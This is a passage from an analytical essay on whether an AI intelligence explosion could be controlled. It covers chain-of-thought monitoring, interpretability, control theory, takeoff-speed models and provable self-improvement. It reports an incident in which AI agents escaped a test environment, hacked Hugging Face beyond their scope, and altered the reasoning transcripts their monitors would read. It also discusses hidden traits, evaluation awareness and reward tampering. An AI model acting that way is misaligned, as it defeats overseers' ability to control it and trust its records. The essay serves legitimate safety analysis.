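People can read some important things in a leading model. They can find out why it switched languages, and sometimes catch it falsifying a score. But at the end of 2026, they still cannot read enough to rule out a hidden trait. This limit is enough to support the first premise of the pessimistic argument, though the stronger claim that people can read nothing important is false.

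### The reasoning that models write down

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations, and on hard tasks some of the reasoning has to appear in the chain of thought. This is because a model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass through its layers. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from that result in another pass.

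*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes the ability to read a model's written reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety. It is fragile because rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to hide the bad parts, and because new architectures may not need written reasoning at all. The paper urges developers to measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning and to consider the results when deciding how to train the next one.

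In the same year, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested how often models disclose what influenced them. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

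Those are poor rates, but following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the models did not need to write it down. The experiment is better evidence about small influences on an answer than about long and difficult schemes. But a hidden trait could well be a small influence, such as a slight preference that affects which training examples a model picks for its successor.

An incident in July 2026 showed how informative written reasoning can be. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing it, and concluded, "We should continue." OpenAI later said that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team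 more than a day before the break-in.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the investigation, notes that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found that agents had researched ways to alter or delete these transcripts, which they expected a scorer to read. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small, successful alterations, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions any attempt to read the model's internal activity. METR was also unable to question the main model involved.

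Models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. He adds that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. As this ability grows, models need written reasoning only for harder tasks, and more of what they do can be seen only with tools that read activations.

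### When the architecture changes

All these methods depend on how current models are built. Circuit tracing replaces one type of layer with a substitute and leaves the attention layers unchanged. The Jacobian lens needs a model that produces words, and a natural language autoencoder needs one that researchers can copy and train to write descriptions. Researchers already have to refit these tools to each new model, which is routine when the general design stays the same. But if an AI redesigns the architecture, they may first have to invent a new tool. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers, the architecture of today's language models, among the field's open problems.

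If the new system is still a network trained by gradient descent, developers would still have access to its internals and could find out fairly soon which parts matter, though working out what those parts mean would take longer.

Latent reasoning would be a fairly modest change of this kind, but it would prevent people from following a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. In 2024 researchers at Meta tested a method called Coconut, which feeds a model's last internal state straight back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic puzzles but worse on school mathematics problems. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 64,000 bits. A network may use only a little of that capacity,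 but an AI whose job is to make its successor more capable would have a reason to try latent reasoning.

Latent reasoning would not be completely unreadable, because researchers could still use their tools to examine the states that the model passes along. But a monitor that reads words would not work, and people would have only the sort of descriptions that Šekrst and Geld distrust.

Byrnes expects a far bigger change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, though it is simple enough for a small genome to specify. He guesses that a system of this kind could reach human level after training on a single gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, reaching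 superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He says such AI is "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

On that schedule, researchers might have a year or less to learn to read a different kind of system, after spending more than a decade on transformers. Even if the code separated expectations from desires, as Byrnes expects, researchers would still have to work out what the AI's learned desires were about.

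His forecast about language models looks weaker than it did in 2025. He expected them to help find the new design only as ordinary software tools do, but OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. A better design is still possible, and this progress may mean that language models find one sooner.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers a more basic obstacle. He is a computer scientist who attended a workshop in October 2026 on the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The participants proposed such different conditions that he concluded they were imagining different outcomes. If the process really takes off, he distinguishes three levels:

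- **More of the same.** The AI is a much stronger version of today's systems. It hacks computers and proves theorems with ease but acts on the physical world only through existing connections.
- **Physical power.** The AI runs robots and factories, and perhaps sends out space probes, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
- **Alien concepts.** The AI conceives of the world in a fundamentally different way, and people cannot grasp what it is doing even if it tries to tell them.

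He compares the third case to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Nobody can explain that choice to a dog, even though it can express a view about dinner. Better tools would not solve this. The Jacobian lens, for example, finds patterns through the words they make more likely. If an AI used a concept that no language has a word for, the lens might return a few loosely related words, or nothing that made sense.

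Conitzer does not say that the third level is likely, and he complains that hardly anyone has thought carefully about which level to expect. He has doubts about the view that human intelligence is universal, so that a person with enough time can understand anything. He imagines aliens who can predict the result of every experiment in Newtonian mechanics but have so little intuition for the subject that they never think of the wheel. People could be in the same position with an advanced AI, able to check its individual predictions without seeing what its ideas make possible. Even if people could eventually understand everything, a fast takeoff would not give them enough time.

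### Using AI to read AI

The most hopeful reply is that AI will speed up interpretability too. It already does much of the routine work. Nobody could label 30 million features by hand, so Anthropic has AI do it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders made AI agents better at identifying the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. Nanda excluded this possibility from his pessimistic forecast, saying that he could not reason well about what huge numbers of AIs doing research might discover.

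AI is speeding up the development of new models, so interpretability research will gain ground only if AI speeds it up even more. Suppose interpretability needs another five years at its present pace and a new generation of models appears every six months. Ten generations will pass before the tools are ready. If AI doubles the speed of both, the tools will be ready in two and a half years, but a new generation will appear every three months, so ten generations will still pass.

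That may be difficult, since AI makes the fastest progress on work that a computer can score, such as finding training methods that raise a model's benchmark results. Explanations have no such score, and the available substitutes can mislead. For example, a good label for a feature should predict when the feature will be active, but a label can do this well by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature represents.

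Experiments like the California swap are a better target for automation. One AI could propose thousands of explanations, each with a prediction about what the original model will do after a particular change, and a simple program could count how many predictions came true. People would not have to trust the AI that proposed the explanations, but they would still have to check that it wasn't choosing easy tests or avoiding the most important parts of the network.

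*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) argues that a system can improve itself completely and autonomously only if it can form and use an adequate description of its own structure. It finds that current models have only partial forms of this ability. If this is right, an AI capable of a sustained takeoff would have a description of itself that people could ask to see. But the argument is about a system that modifies itself. An AI could instead train a better successor without being able to explain how it works, as engineers have done for years. A description written for the AI's own use might also make no sense to people.

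For now, people who rely on AI to read AI often have no choice. The Hugging Face incident produced so much text that investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. Conitzer expects this dependence to become harder to resist as the systems improve. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule a program that labels the defendant high-risk, even if the program gives little explanation. It would be harder still to reject an AI's advice to approve a new AI if both were far more capable than any person.

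## What a controllable takeoff would require

### Pace, direction and stopping

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people might set up the initial conditions of an intelligence explosion so that they survive it. In the book's blurb, this question is "How could one achieve a controlled detonation?" A demolition crew controls a detonation by deciding beforehand where each charge goes and when it fires, and after that it can only watch. Yudkowsky similarly hoped in 2008 that the builders would get the goals right before the takeoff began. If people could also intervene once a takeoff was under way, they would not have to get everything right in advance.

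Control in this fuller sense combines three abilities. Setting the pace means people can choose, at least within some range, how quickly capability rises and how much time passes between generations. Setting the direction means they can choose what later systems are disposed to do and correct those dispositions if they drift. Stopping means they can halt the process whenever they choose and it stays halted.

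People could have some of these abilities without the others. A company that owns the computers can slow its own research by rationing them, even if it doesn't know what goals its models have. Switching off a data centre doesn't require any knowledge of the weights either, but this stops the AI only if it has not copied itself elsewhere, which nobody can take for granted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Rival companies may also continue their research, which makes a pause partly a political problem.

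Opacity mainly threatens people's control over the direction of a takeoff, because setting the direction requires knowing about dispositions that the systems may not have shown yet. Setting the pace requires a rough idea of how capable the systems are, which people can get from tests and from the work the systems do. Opacity also makes stopping harder, because people who can't tell that a system's goals have drifted have no reason to shut it down.

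### Predicting without understanding

AI developers routinely make predictions about systems that nobody can read. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson recount in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. To make such forecasts, researchers train a series of small models, plot performance against computing power and extend the curve, without needing to know what any of the weights mean. METR also derives its trend in time horizons entirely from watching models succeed or fail at tasks. These forecasts concern how much a system will be able to do, but people also want to know what it will choose to do.

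Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that a master will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict a single move. Chess ratings make such predictions precise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that these ratings rest on a model that gives each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. If one player is ten times as strong, the odds are ten to one. Statisticians can estimate these strengths from past results alone.

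Using a chess master's rating to forecast a win assumes that the master wants to win. The rating doesn't help if somebody has bribed the master to lose. Similarly, people might be able to predict what a very capable AI would achieve if they knew its goal. Without that knowledge, they could predict only that the AI would probably achieve its goal, whatever that was.

A brain emulation would be predictable in a different way. An emulation is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Its makers would have to copy the connections between neurons, but they wouldn't have to know which ones stored a memory or made the person loyal to a friend. The emulation could be as hard to interpret as the brain itself. Yet the friend could probably predict whether it would keep a promise, because it would have the person's character.

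That advantage might not last through a takeoff. An emulation might run a thousand times faster than the people around it, work mostly with copies of itself and edit its own brain to think better. After enough edits, what the friend knew about the original person would no longer apply to the emulation. A company that trains a new model much as it trained the last one has a weaker form of the same advantage, and loses it when the training method changes.

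A system can also be fully transparent and still unpredictable. Take any number *x* between 0 and 1 and apply this rule repeatedly:

*x*(next) = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The rule is fully visible, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average, so an error in the tenth decimal place ruins the forecast after about 33 steps. Some questions about the sequence are still easy to answer. It stays between 0 and 1, and from almost any starting point it spends half its time above 0.5 in the long run.

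The sequence is also easy to control. If *x* is exactly 0.75, it stays there. If it is 0.7501, the next value is about 0.7498, so the deviation has doubled and changed sign. Someone who measures *x* at every step and nudges it back can hold it near 0.75 indefinitely, even if they can't forecast what it would do if left alone. Noticing deviations while they are small can be enough for control.

### The unseen must not grow

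Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, has an exact version of this idea. Suppose that a list of numbers, *x*, describes the complete state of a system, and that at each step:

*x*(next) = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx*

The controller chooses the inputs *u* and sees only the measurements *y*. The table of numbers *A* determines how the system changes by itself, *B* how the inputs affect it, and *C* what the instruments measure. The system is linear, which means roughly that doubling the state and the inputs doubles everything that follows.

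A linear system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. It is *observable* if a long enough record of its measurements and inputs determines its whole state. Engineers often need only a weaker property than observability, called *detectability*. The state can be described as a mixture of modes, which are patterns that the system multiplies by a fixed factor at every step. A mode grows if its factor is larger than 1 and dies away if the factor is smaller than 1. A system is detectable if every mode that the measurements miss dies away.

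By a standard theorem, feedback based on the measurements can always bring the system back to its target if and only if the inputs can influence and the measurements can reveal every mode that doesn't die away by itself.

Controlling a system requires measuring its growing modes. If two copies of a system differ only in how much they contain of a growing mode that the instruments miss, the instruments give the same readings for both, so the controller makes the same corrections. The difference between the copies then grows exactly as it would have without any corrections, and at least one copy must end up far from its target, whatever controller is used.

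If the measurements reveal every growing mode, engineers can run a simulation alongside the real system and adjust it whenever its predicted readings are wrong. The simulation gradually comes to match the real system, and the controller can use the simulated values for the parts of the system that are not measured.

In a takeoff, the modes would be a model's dispositions, the inputs would be developers' training choices, and the measurements would be everything people use to check the model. If the theorem applied, opacity would prevent control only when a disposition grew that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests could detect. Experiments on whether hidden dispositions grow therefore matter a great deal to the pessimistic argument.

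A real takeoff would not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. The engineers' simulation relies on knowing *A*, *B* and *C*, and nobody can write down the equivalent for a model that trains its successor. A new architecture could also introduce dispositions that the old description of the system could not represent.

Measurement is a bigger problem. In a linear system, a mode that is twice as large shows up twice as strongly. But a language model might have a disposition that appears only under a rare condition, so every test would miss it until that condition occurs. A model that recognises when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, might also behave well because of the test, whereas reading a thermometer doesn't change the temperature of the room.

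For a linear system, engineers can also design the estimating part and the correcting part separately and then combine them. This does not hold in general for nonlinear systems, and AI training can break it. If developers train a model to produce good readings on an instrument, the model may learn to change the readings while keeping the trait they were meant to measure. On the other hand, the linear model can overstate the danger because it assumes that a growing mode grows forever, whereas a real trait might level off while still harmless.

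### How much warning

The following example is invented, but it shows how growth and measurement interact. Suppose a hidden trait has a size of 0.001 in the first system, which counts as generation 0, and grows 1.5-fold with each generation. People lose control when its size reaches 1. After *n* generations its size is:

0.001 × 1.5^*n*

The trait's size is 0.985 in generation 17 and 1.48 in generation 18, so control is lost in generation 18. An instrument that can detect a size of 0.01 first picks up the trait in generation 6, while one that can detect only sizes of 0.2 or more picks it up in generation 14.

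| Smallest size detected | Trait first noticed | Warning | If a generation takes three months | If a generation takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Generation 6 | 12 generations | 3 years | 12 days |
| 0.2 | Generation 14 | 4 generations | 1 year | 4 days |

Suppose developers need six months to find the cause of the trait and fix it. Either instrument gives them enough time if each generation takes three months, but neither does if each takes one day. With one-day generations, even a perfect instrument that detected the trait in generation 0 would give them only 18 days, so better interpretability cannot solve the problem unless people also slow the process down.

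The example so far assumes that developers can remove a trait of any size below 1. Suppose instead that they can reduce it by at most 0.2 per generation, after it has grown. A trait of size 0.3 grows to 0.45 and is then cut to 0.25, so it shrinks overall. But a trait of size 0.5 grows to 0.75 and is cut only to 0.55. Any trait above 0.4 keeps growing despite the cuts, and the trait in the example passes that size in generation 15. Developers therefore have one generation of warning instead of four.

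### What sets the pace

Forethought's model of a takeoff starts when AI can do all AI research. It holds the amount of hardware fixed, so further progress has to come from better software. In a simplified version, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, and the same computers can run two researchers.

What happens next depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the next two doublings take 6 papers and then 18, two researchers need three months for the first of these and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress fizzles. But if they take 3 papers and then 4.5, the researchers need a month and a half and then just over a month. Each doubling now takes three quarters as long as the one before, so the times add up to a finite total:

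2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 months

In the model, the number of researchers becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but perhaps not until AI had improved enormously.

Which of these cases occurs depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

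Software progress could be hard to handle even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, doublings speed up, and the fifth takes less than five days.

Forethought's best guess from historical data was that *r* is between 1 and 4. But researchers in that period had more computing power for their experiments every year, which may explain some of the progress. If hardware is held fixed, the estimate falls to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

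*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But for two of the three areas, the 90 percent range includes values below 1.

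People might be able to control the pace of a takeoff without understanding the internal workings of any model. Forethought suggests that they could tighten restrictions when progress seemed too fast and loosen them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID lockdowns. This kind of feedback control would require measuring only overall progress. The comparison also shows the danger of delay, since infections kept multiplying while governments decided what to do.

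### The case against an explosion

Some researchers doubt that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) expects very rapid progress but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. He argues that each further gain takes more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which weakens this last point, although a process can speed up for a while without being self-sustaining.

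Naam appears to rely on a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), but the paper itself finds a much smaller gap. It examines whether AI could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For AI to keep accelerating this way, the paper calculates, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. It roughly estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. On these estimates, the effect would have to be about 1.7 times as large.

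Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed the result in a note for METR (2026). They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as a shortage of data, computing power or experiments, or AI that gets better at research without getting better at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their calibration as "very loose".

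Another doubt is that *r* leaves out differences in capability. In the simplest models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks.

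An explosion requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI still can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both have to exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency only just exceeds the threshold.

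When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49 percent of runs, but he warns against treating this as a probability. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of runs. Better measurements of efficiency could settle much of the remaining disagreement, and AI companies are in the best position to make them. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and for training, either of which could still prevent an explosion.

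*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a more philosophical objection, distinguishing an individual's intelligence from a more general ability to solve problems with tools and technology, which it calls techne. People's growing power over the world has come much more from techne than from any change in their intelligence. The paper concludes that the transition to very powerful AI would be prolonged and that human organisations could control it.

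This is a good reason not to expect one clever program to match a whole civilisation overnight. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which already have the tools and can run many copies of a model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached the level of an expert researcher at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least two million such researchers.

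### How long a generation takes

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. But Ord points out that each turn of a real improvement loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If every generation takes at least a month, only a limited number can fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a particular date.

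Infinitely many generations of improvement could fit into a finite time only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the times instead shrank in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, their sum would grow without limit, so infinitely many generations would not fit into any finite time, however much each generation improved on the last.

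Ord thinks the generation time probably has a minimum. He describes a plausible takeoff in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the work from people, becomes a fast but steady exponential once the generation time reaches that minimum, and finally levels off. Growth might level off well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because silicon chips or the available training data had reached their limits.

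People in the middle of such a takeoff might not be able to tell where it was heading. In the continuous models, capability never becomes infinite if it rises at a rate proportional to its own 0.999th power, but it does if the power is 1.001. No measurement of AI progress is nearly accurate enough to distinguish these cases. Ord adds that even perfect measurements over a limited period wouldn't be enough, because the pattern could change later. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

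Control depends more on whether people can act within a single generation of AI systems than on whether the curve ever becomes infinite. Nuclear engineers face the same problem. In an ordinary reactor, most of the neutrons from a fission cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, which is too fast for machinery to respond. But less than 1 percent of the neutrons emerge seconds later, and designers make sure that the chain reaction, unlike the one in a bomb, can't sustain itself without them. The reaction then changes slowly enough for control rods to keep up.

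Long training runs, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues, currently slow AI development in a similar way. But companies in a race would have good reason to shorten them. In Forethought's example, a company with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could make its training run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Some improvement loops are already very short. An AI might take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, for example, though Ord expects loops like that to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

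Keeping generations long would not be enough if each one changed much more than the last. If the invented trait grew tenfold per generation instead of 1.5-fold, it would reach 0.01 in generation 1, 0.1 in generation 2 and 1 in generation 3. With three-month generations, the better instrument would give six months of warning instead of three years, and the weaker one would give none. A rule that set a minimum time between generations would therefore also have to limit how much models could change from one generation to the next.

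## Self-improvement backed by proof

In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that could change itself a billion times without needing anyone to catch its mistakes. Such an AI would prove that each change was safe before making it, which requires a system transparent enough to reason about mathematically. Nobody has built one, but researchers have worked out much of what it would need. Some of the difficulties they found are unrelated to opacity.

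### Why anyone wanted proof

Small independent risks compound over many changes. If each change has a one in a thousand chance of corrupting a system's goals, those goals have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand changes. For a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion changes, the risk per change must be no more than about one in a hundred billion.

Testing can't establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻¹¹. If a system passes *N* independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻¹¹ would take 300 billion flawless tests, or about 9,500 years at one test per second.

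Yudkowsky wanted proof to keep risk from building up from one self-modification to the next, though he was not seeking absolute safety. He explained why in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post introducing a paper he had written with Marcello Herreshoff. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so the risk lies in the axioms, and if they are true and the checking works, the billionth theorem is as trustworthy as the first.

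Suppose the only risk to the AI is a 1 percent chance that an axiom is false and ruins everything. The AI then has a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion changes. If each change instead carried an independent 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving just a thousand would be about 1 in 23,000.

This also shows how much the argument depends on mistakes being independent from one change to the next, which is doubtful even for an AI that doesn't use proofs. An AI that judges all its changes by the same method will tend to make the same kinds of mistake. Ten good changes are therefore some evidence that the method has no serious flaw and that the eleventh change will be good too, at least if such a flaw would show up often.

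The risk of each change may also fall as the AI gets better at checking. If the first change has a 1 percent chance of failing and each later change is a tenth as risky as the one before, the total risk never exceeds about 1.1 percent. But nobody has shown that risks would fall that fast, and later changes may be harder to judge.

Errors may also be reversible. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the AI's goals and, once they are spoiled, a one-in-ten chance of restoring them. In the long run, the AI would still have the right goals about 99 percent of the time. But the assumed repair rate may be too high. An AI whose goals have changed may know exactly what its makers intended and have no reason to return to it. If the flaw is in the part that judges changes, the AI may also reject the repair as a mistake. Repair is more plausible when someone other than the AI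 checks the changes.

Even without repair, a process can be risky at every step and still safe overall. Let *X* be a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which there is no recovery. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected score after the next change is at least as high as the present score. After *n* changes the expected score is then at least the starting score, *X*₀. Because the score never exceeds 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is also at least *X*₀:

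*X*₀ ≤ E[*X*ₙ] ≤ P(*X*ₙ > 0)

An AI whose score starts at 0.99 has at least a 99 percent chance of never reaching catastrophe. This states the goal neatly, but nobody knows how to calculate such a score for a real AI or ensure that no change lowers it on average.

So the compounding argument describes one possible bad case. It is also weaker for a company that trains fifty generations of models than for a program that edits itself a billion times. But nobody can measure how often today's models fail to preserve their goals, so even fifty generations might be too many.

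### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes the purest version of provable self-improvement. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with some ordinary method for acting in the world, a list of axioms and a program that searches for proofs. The axioms describe how the hardware gets from one state to the next, what the machine's own code is, and what it may assume about its environment. They also define its utility *u*, for example as the total reward *r* that it can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

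*u* = E[*r*(now) + *r*(next step) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. It is looking for a proof of a "target theorem", which states that at a certain moment:

*u*(switch to the new program) > *u*(keep the present program)

When it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new program may have a different proof searcher, or none.

The machine makes the first rewrite it finds for which it can prove that switching now is better than waiting. Keeping the present program includes continuing to search, so the theorem covers every rewrite that the machine might find if it waited. Schmidhuber calls the result globally optimal, given the axioms, utility function and searcher that the machine began with.

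The proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take only a moment, it may be easy to prove that the machine should make it.

Finding proofs is the hard part. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives exponentially less to longer ones. If there are ten possible instructions, a program thirty instructions long gets about 10⁻³⁰ of the time. If that program could find the proof in one second by itself, the whole search might take 10³⁰ seconds, about two trillion times the age of the universe. The search is still technically of optimal order, because the multiplier doesn't grow as the problem gets harder.

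The machine also has to pass up any change it can't prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove some true statements, and some of these could be about useful rewrites. Jiang Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement. This need not matter much in practice, because a machine can stick to changes it can analyse.

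Engineers often adopt changes without proof, although Schmidhuber wasn't worried about unprovable improvements, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". They switched to the transformer architecture because it did well in experiments, though nobody had proved that it would. A developer who waited for a proof would have fallen far behind, and the same competitive pressure makes the pessimist expect opaque systems to take off first.

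Even a practical Gödel machine might not be safe. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two specific input bits are both 1. If the machine could take control of whatever sets those bits, it might prove that doing so was an improvement. The proof would be valid even though the task the reward was meant to represent would go undone.

The hardware axioms can fail in a similar way. Thompson's evolved circuit depended on cells that the diagram showed as unconnected to the output. A proof based on the diagram would have wrongly implied that those cells didn't matter.

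### Trusting a successor

A Gödel machine may hand control to a new program that will make further changes, so it has to assess how well the new program will judge those changes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in separate work. They described agents as *tiling* if they approve of building successors with the same goals and much the same way of making decisions, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

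Imagine an AI called A that acts only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. A wants to build B, which thinks faster but follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. A can't check all of B's actions in advance, because if it could, it would hardly need B. It has to use a general argument:

1. B will act only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
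3. So all of B's actions will be safe.

People would find this convincing, and A's designers presumably used the same argument to convince themselves that A was safe. But A can't use it, because *T* can't establish the second step. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*S* for "*T* proves *S*". Then for any sentence *S*:

if *T* proves (□*S* → *S*), then *T* proves *S*

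In words, unless *T* can prove *S*, it can't confirm that its proof of *S* would be trustworthy. For example, if *T* could prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", then *T* would also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. A can therefore approve only those of B's actions that it can already prove safe itself, so it can't trust a successor that is better at finding safe actions.

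One partial solution is to give A a stronger system, consisting of *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. A can then trust B, which uses plain *T*. But B can trust only a successor that uses a system weaker than *T*, and each later generation faces the same restriction. The designers could start with a system strong enough to last a billion generations, but each generation would be able to prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found more technical constructions that avoid this loss of strength. They concluded that these get around the obstacle but only partly address the "underlying puzzles of rational coherence", and they left open how to extend the approach to agents that reason with probabilities.

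The relevance of this work was controversial from the start. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted. In the post, Yudkowsky had defended working on a simplified model with an analogy to chess. He argued that a program that plays perfectly with infinite computing power is no use in practice, but somebody who couldn't describe one would be too confused to build a real chess program.

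The commenter's doubts have held up fairly well. The AI systems of 2026 are trained networks, and none of them decides what to do by searching for proofs in a fixed formal system. Löb's theorem hasn't stopped anyone from using one model to train another, because nobody asks the first model to prove that the second is safe.

In a later paper, *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) do not require the agent to produce a proof. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and then ask when an agent trusts its own future self.

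Sometimes an agent should change how it makes decisions. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and will not remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that considers one press at a time may press red because it expects to press red on the other occasion. It would do better to rewrite itself to choose one plan for both occasions.

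Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the world rewards only what the agent does and not how it thinks. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, and the two are equally good under this fairness assumption. But the result comes close to assuming its conclusion, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. For agents that decide as they go along, Demski and colleagues also have to assume that the agent doesn't fall into traps like the one with the buttons, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

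They present these results as sketches, still far from offering practical advice. Even a finished theory of this kind would have limits. An agent that doesn't want to change its goals may still change them by accident, for instance by choosing training data with an effect it failed to predict. And an agent with bad goals might tile just as well as one with good goals.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A broader programme aims for proofs about an AI's effects on the world, whether or not the AI modifies itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that the developers of very capable systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. Such a guarantee requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the AI will meet the specification if the model is right. The guarantee could be a proof or an upper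 limit on the probability of harm.

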